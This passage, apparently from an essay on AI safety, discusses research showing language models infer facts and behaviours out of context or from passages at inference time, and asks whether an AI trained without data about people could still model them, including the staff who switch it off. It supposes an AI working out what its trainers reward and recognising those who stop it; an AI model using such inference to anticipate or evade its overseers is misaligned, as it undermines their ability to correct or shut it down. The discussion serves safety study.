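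*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related finding by Betley and colleagues that models that learn a behaviour from examples can describe it, even if the examples contain no description of it. An AI might therefore work out some of what its trainers reward without being told.

The models were unreliable on harder problems, and the researchers had designed the training sets to make the inference possible. The models also knew about Paris from earlier training, so they only had to discover that City 50337 was Paris. An AI that had never encountered information about people would have no such knowledge. But if it had learned a general concept of an agent from other programs, it might need only a few clues to recognize that whoever kept switching it off was another agent.

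An AI trained without data about people might still learn to model them without further training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about dangerous biology along with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well even though they had not learned the facts in training. An AI could similarly use what it observed of people once it was deployed, as the cooking-game learners did with new partners while their networks' weights stayed fixed. Its developers would then have to keep people out of everything it observed after training too, including the behaviour of the staff who could stop it.
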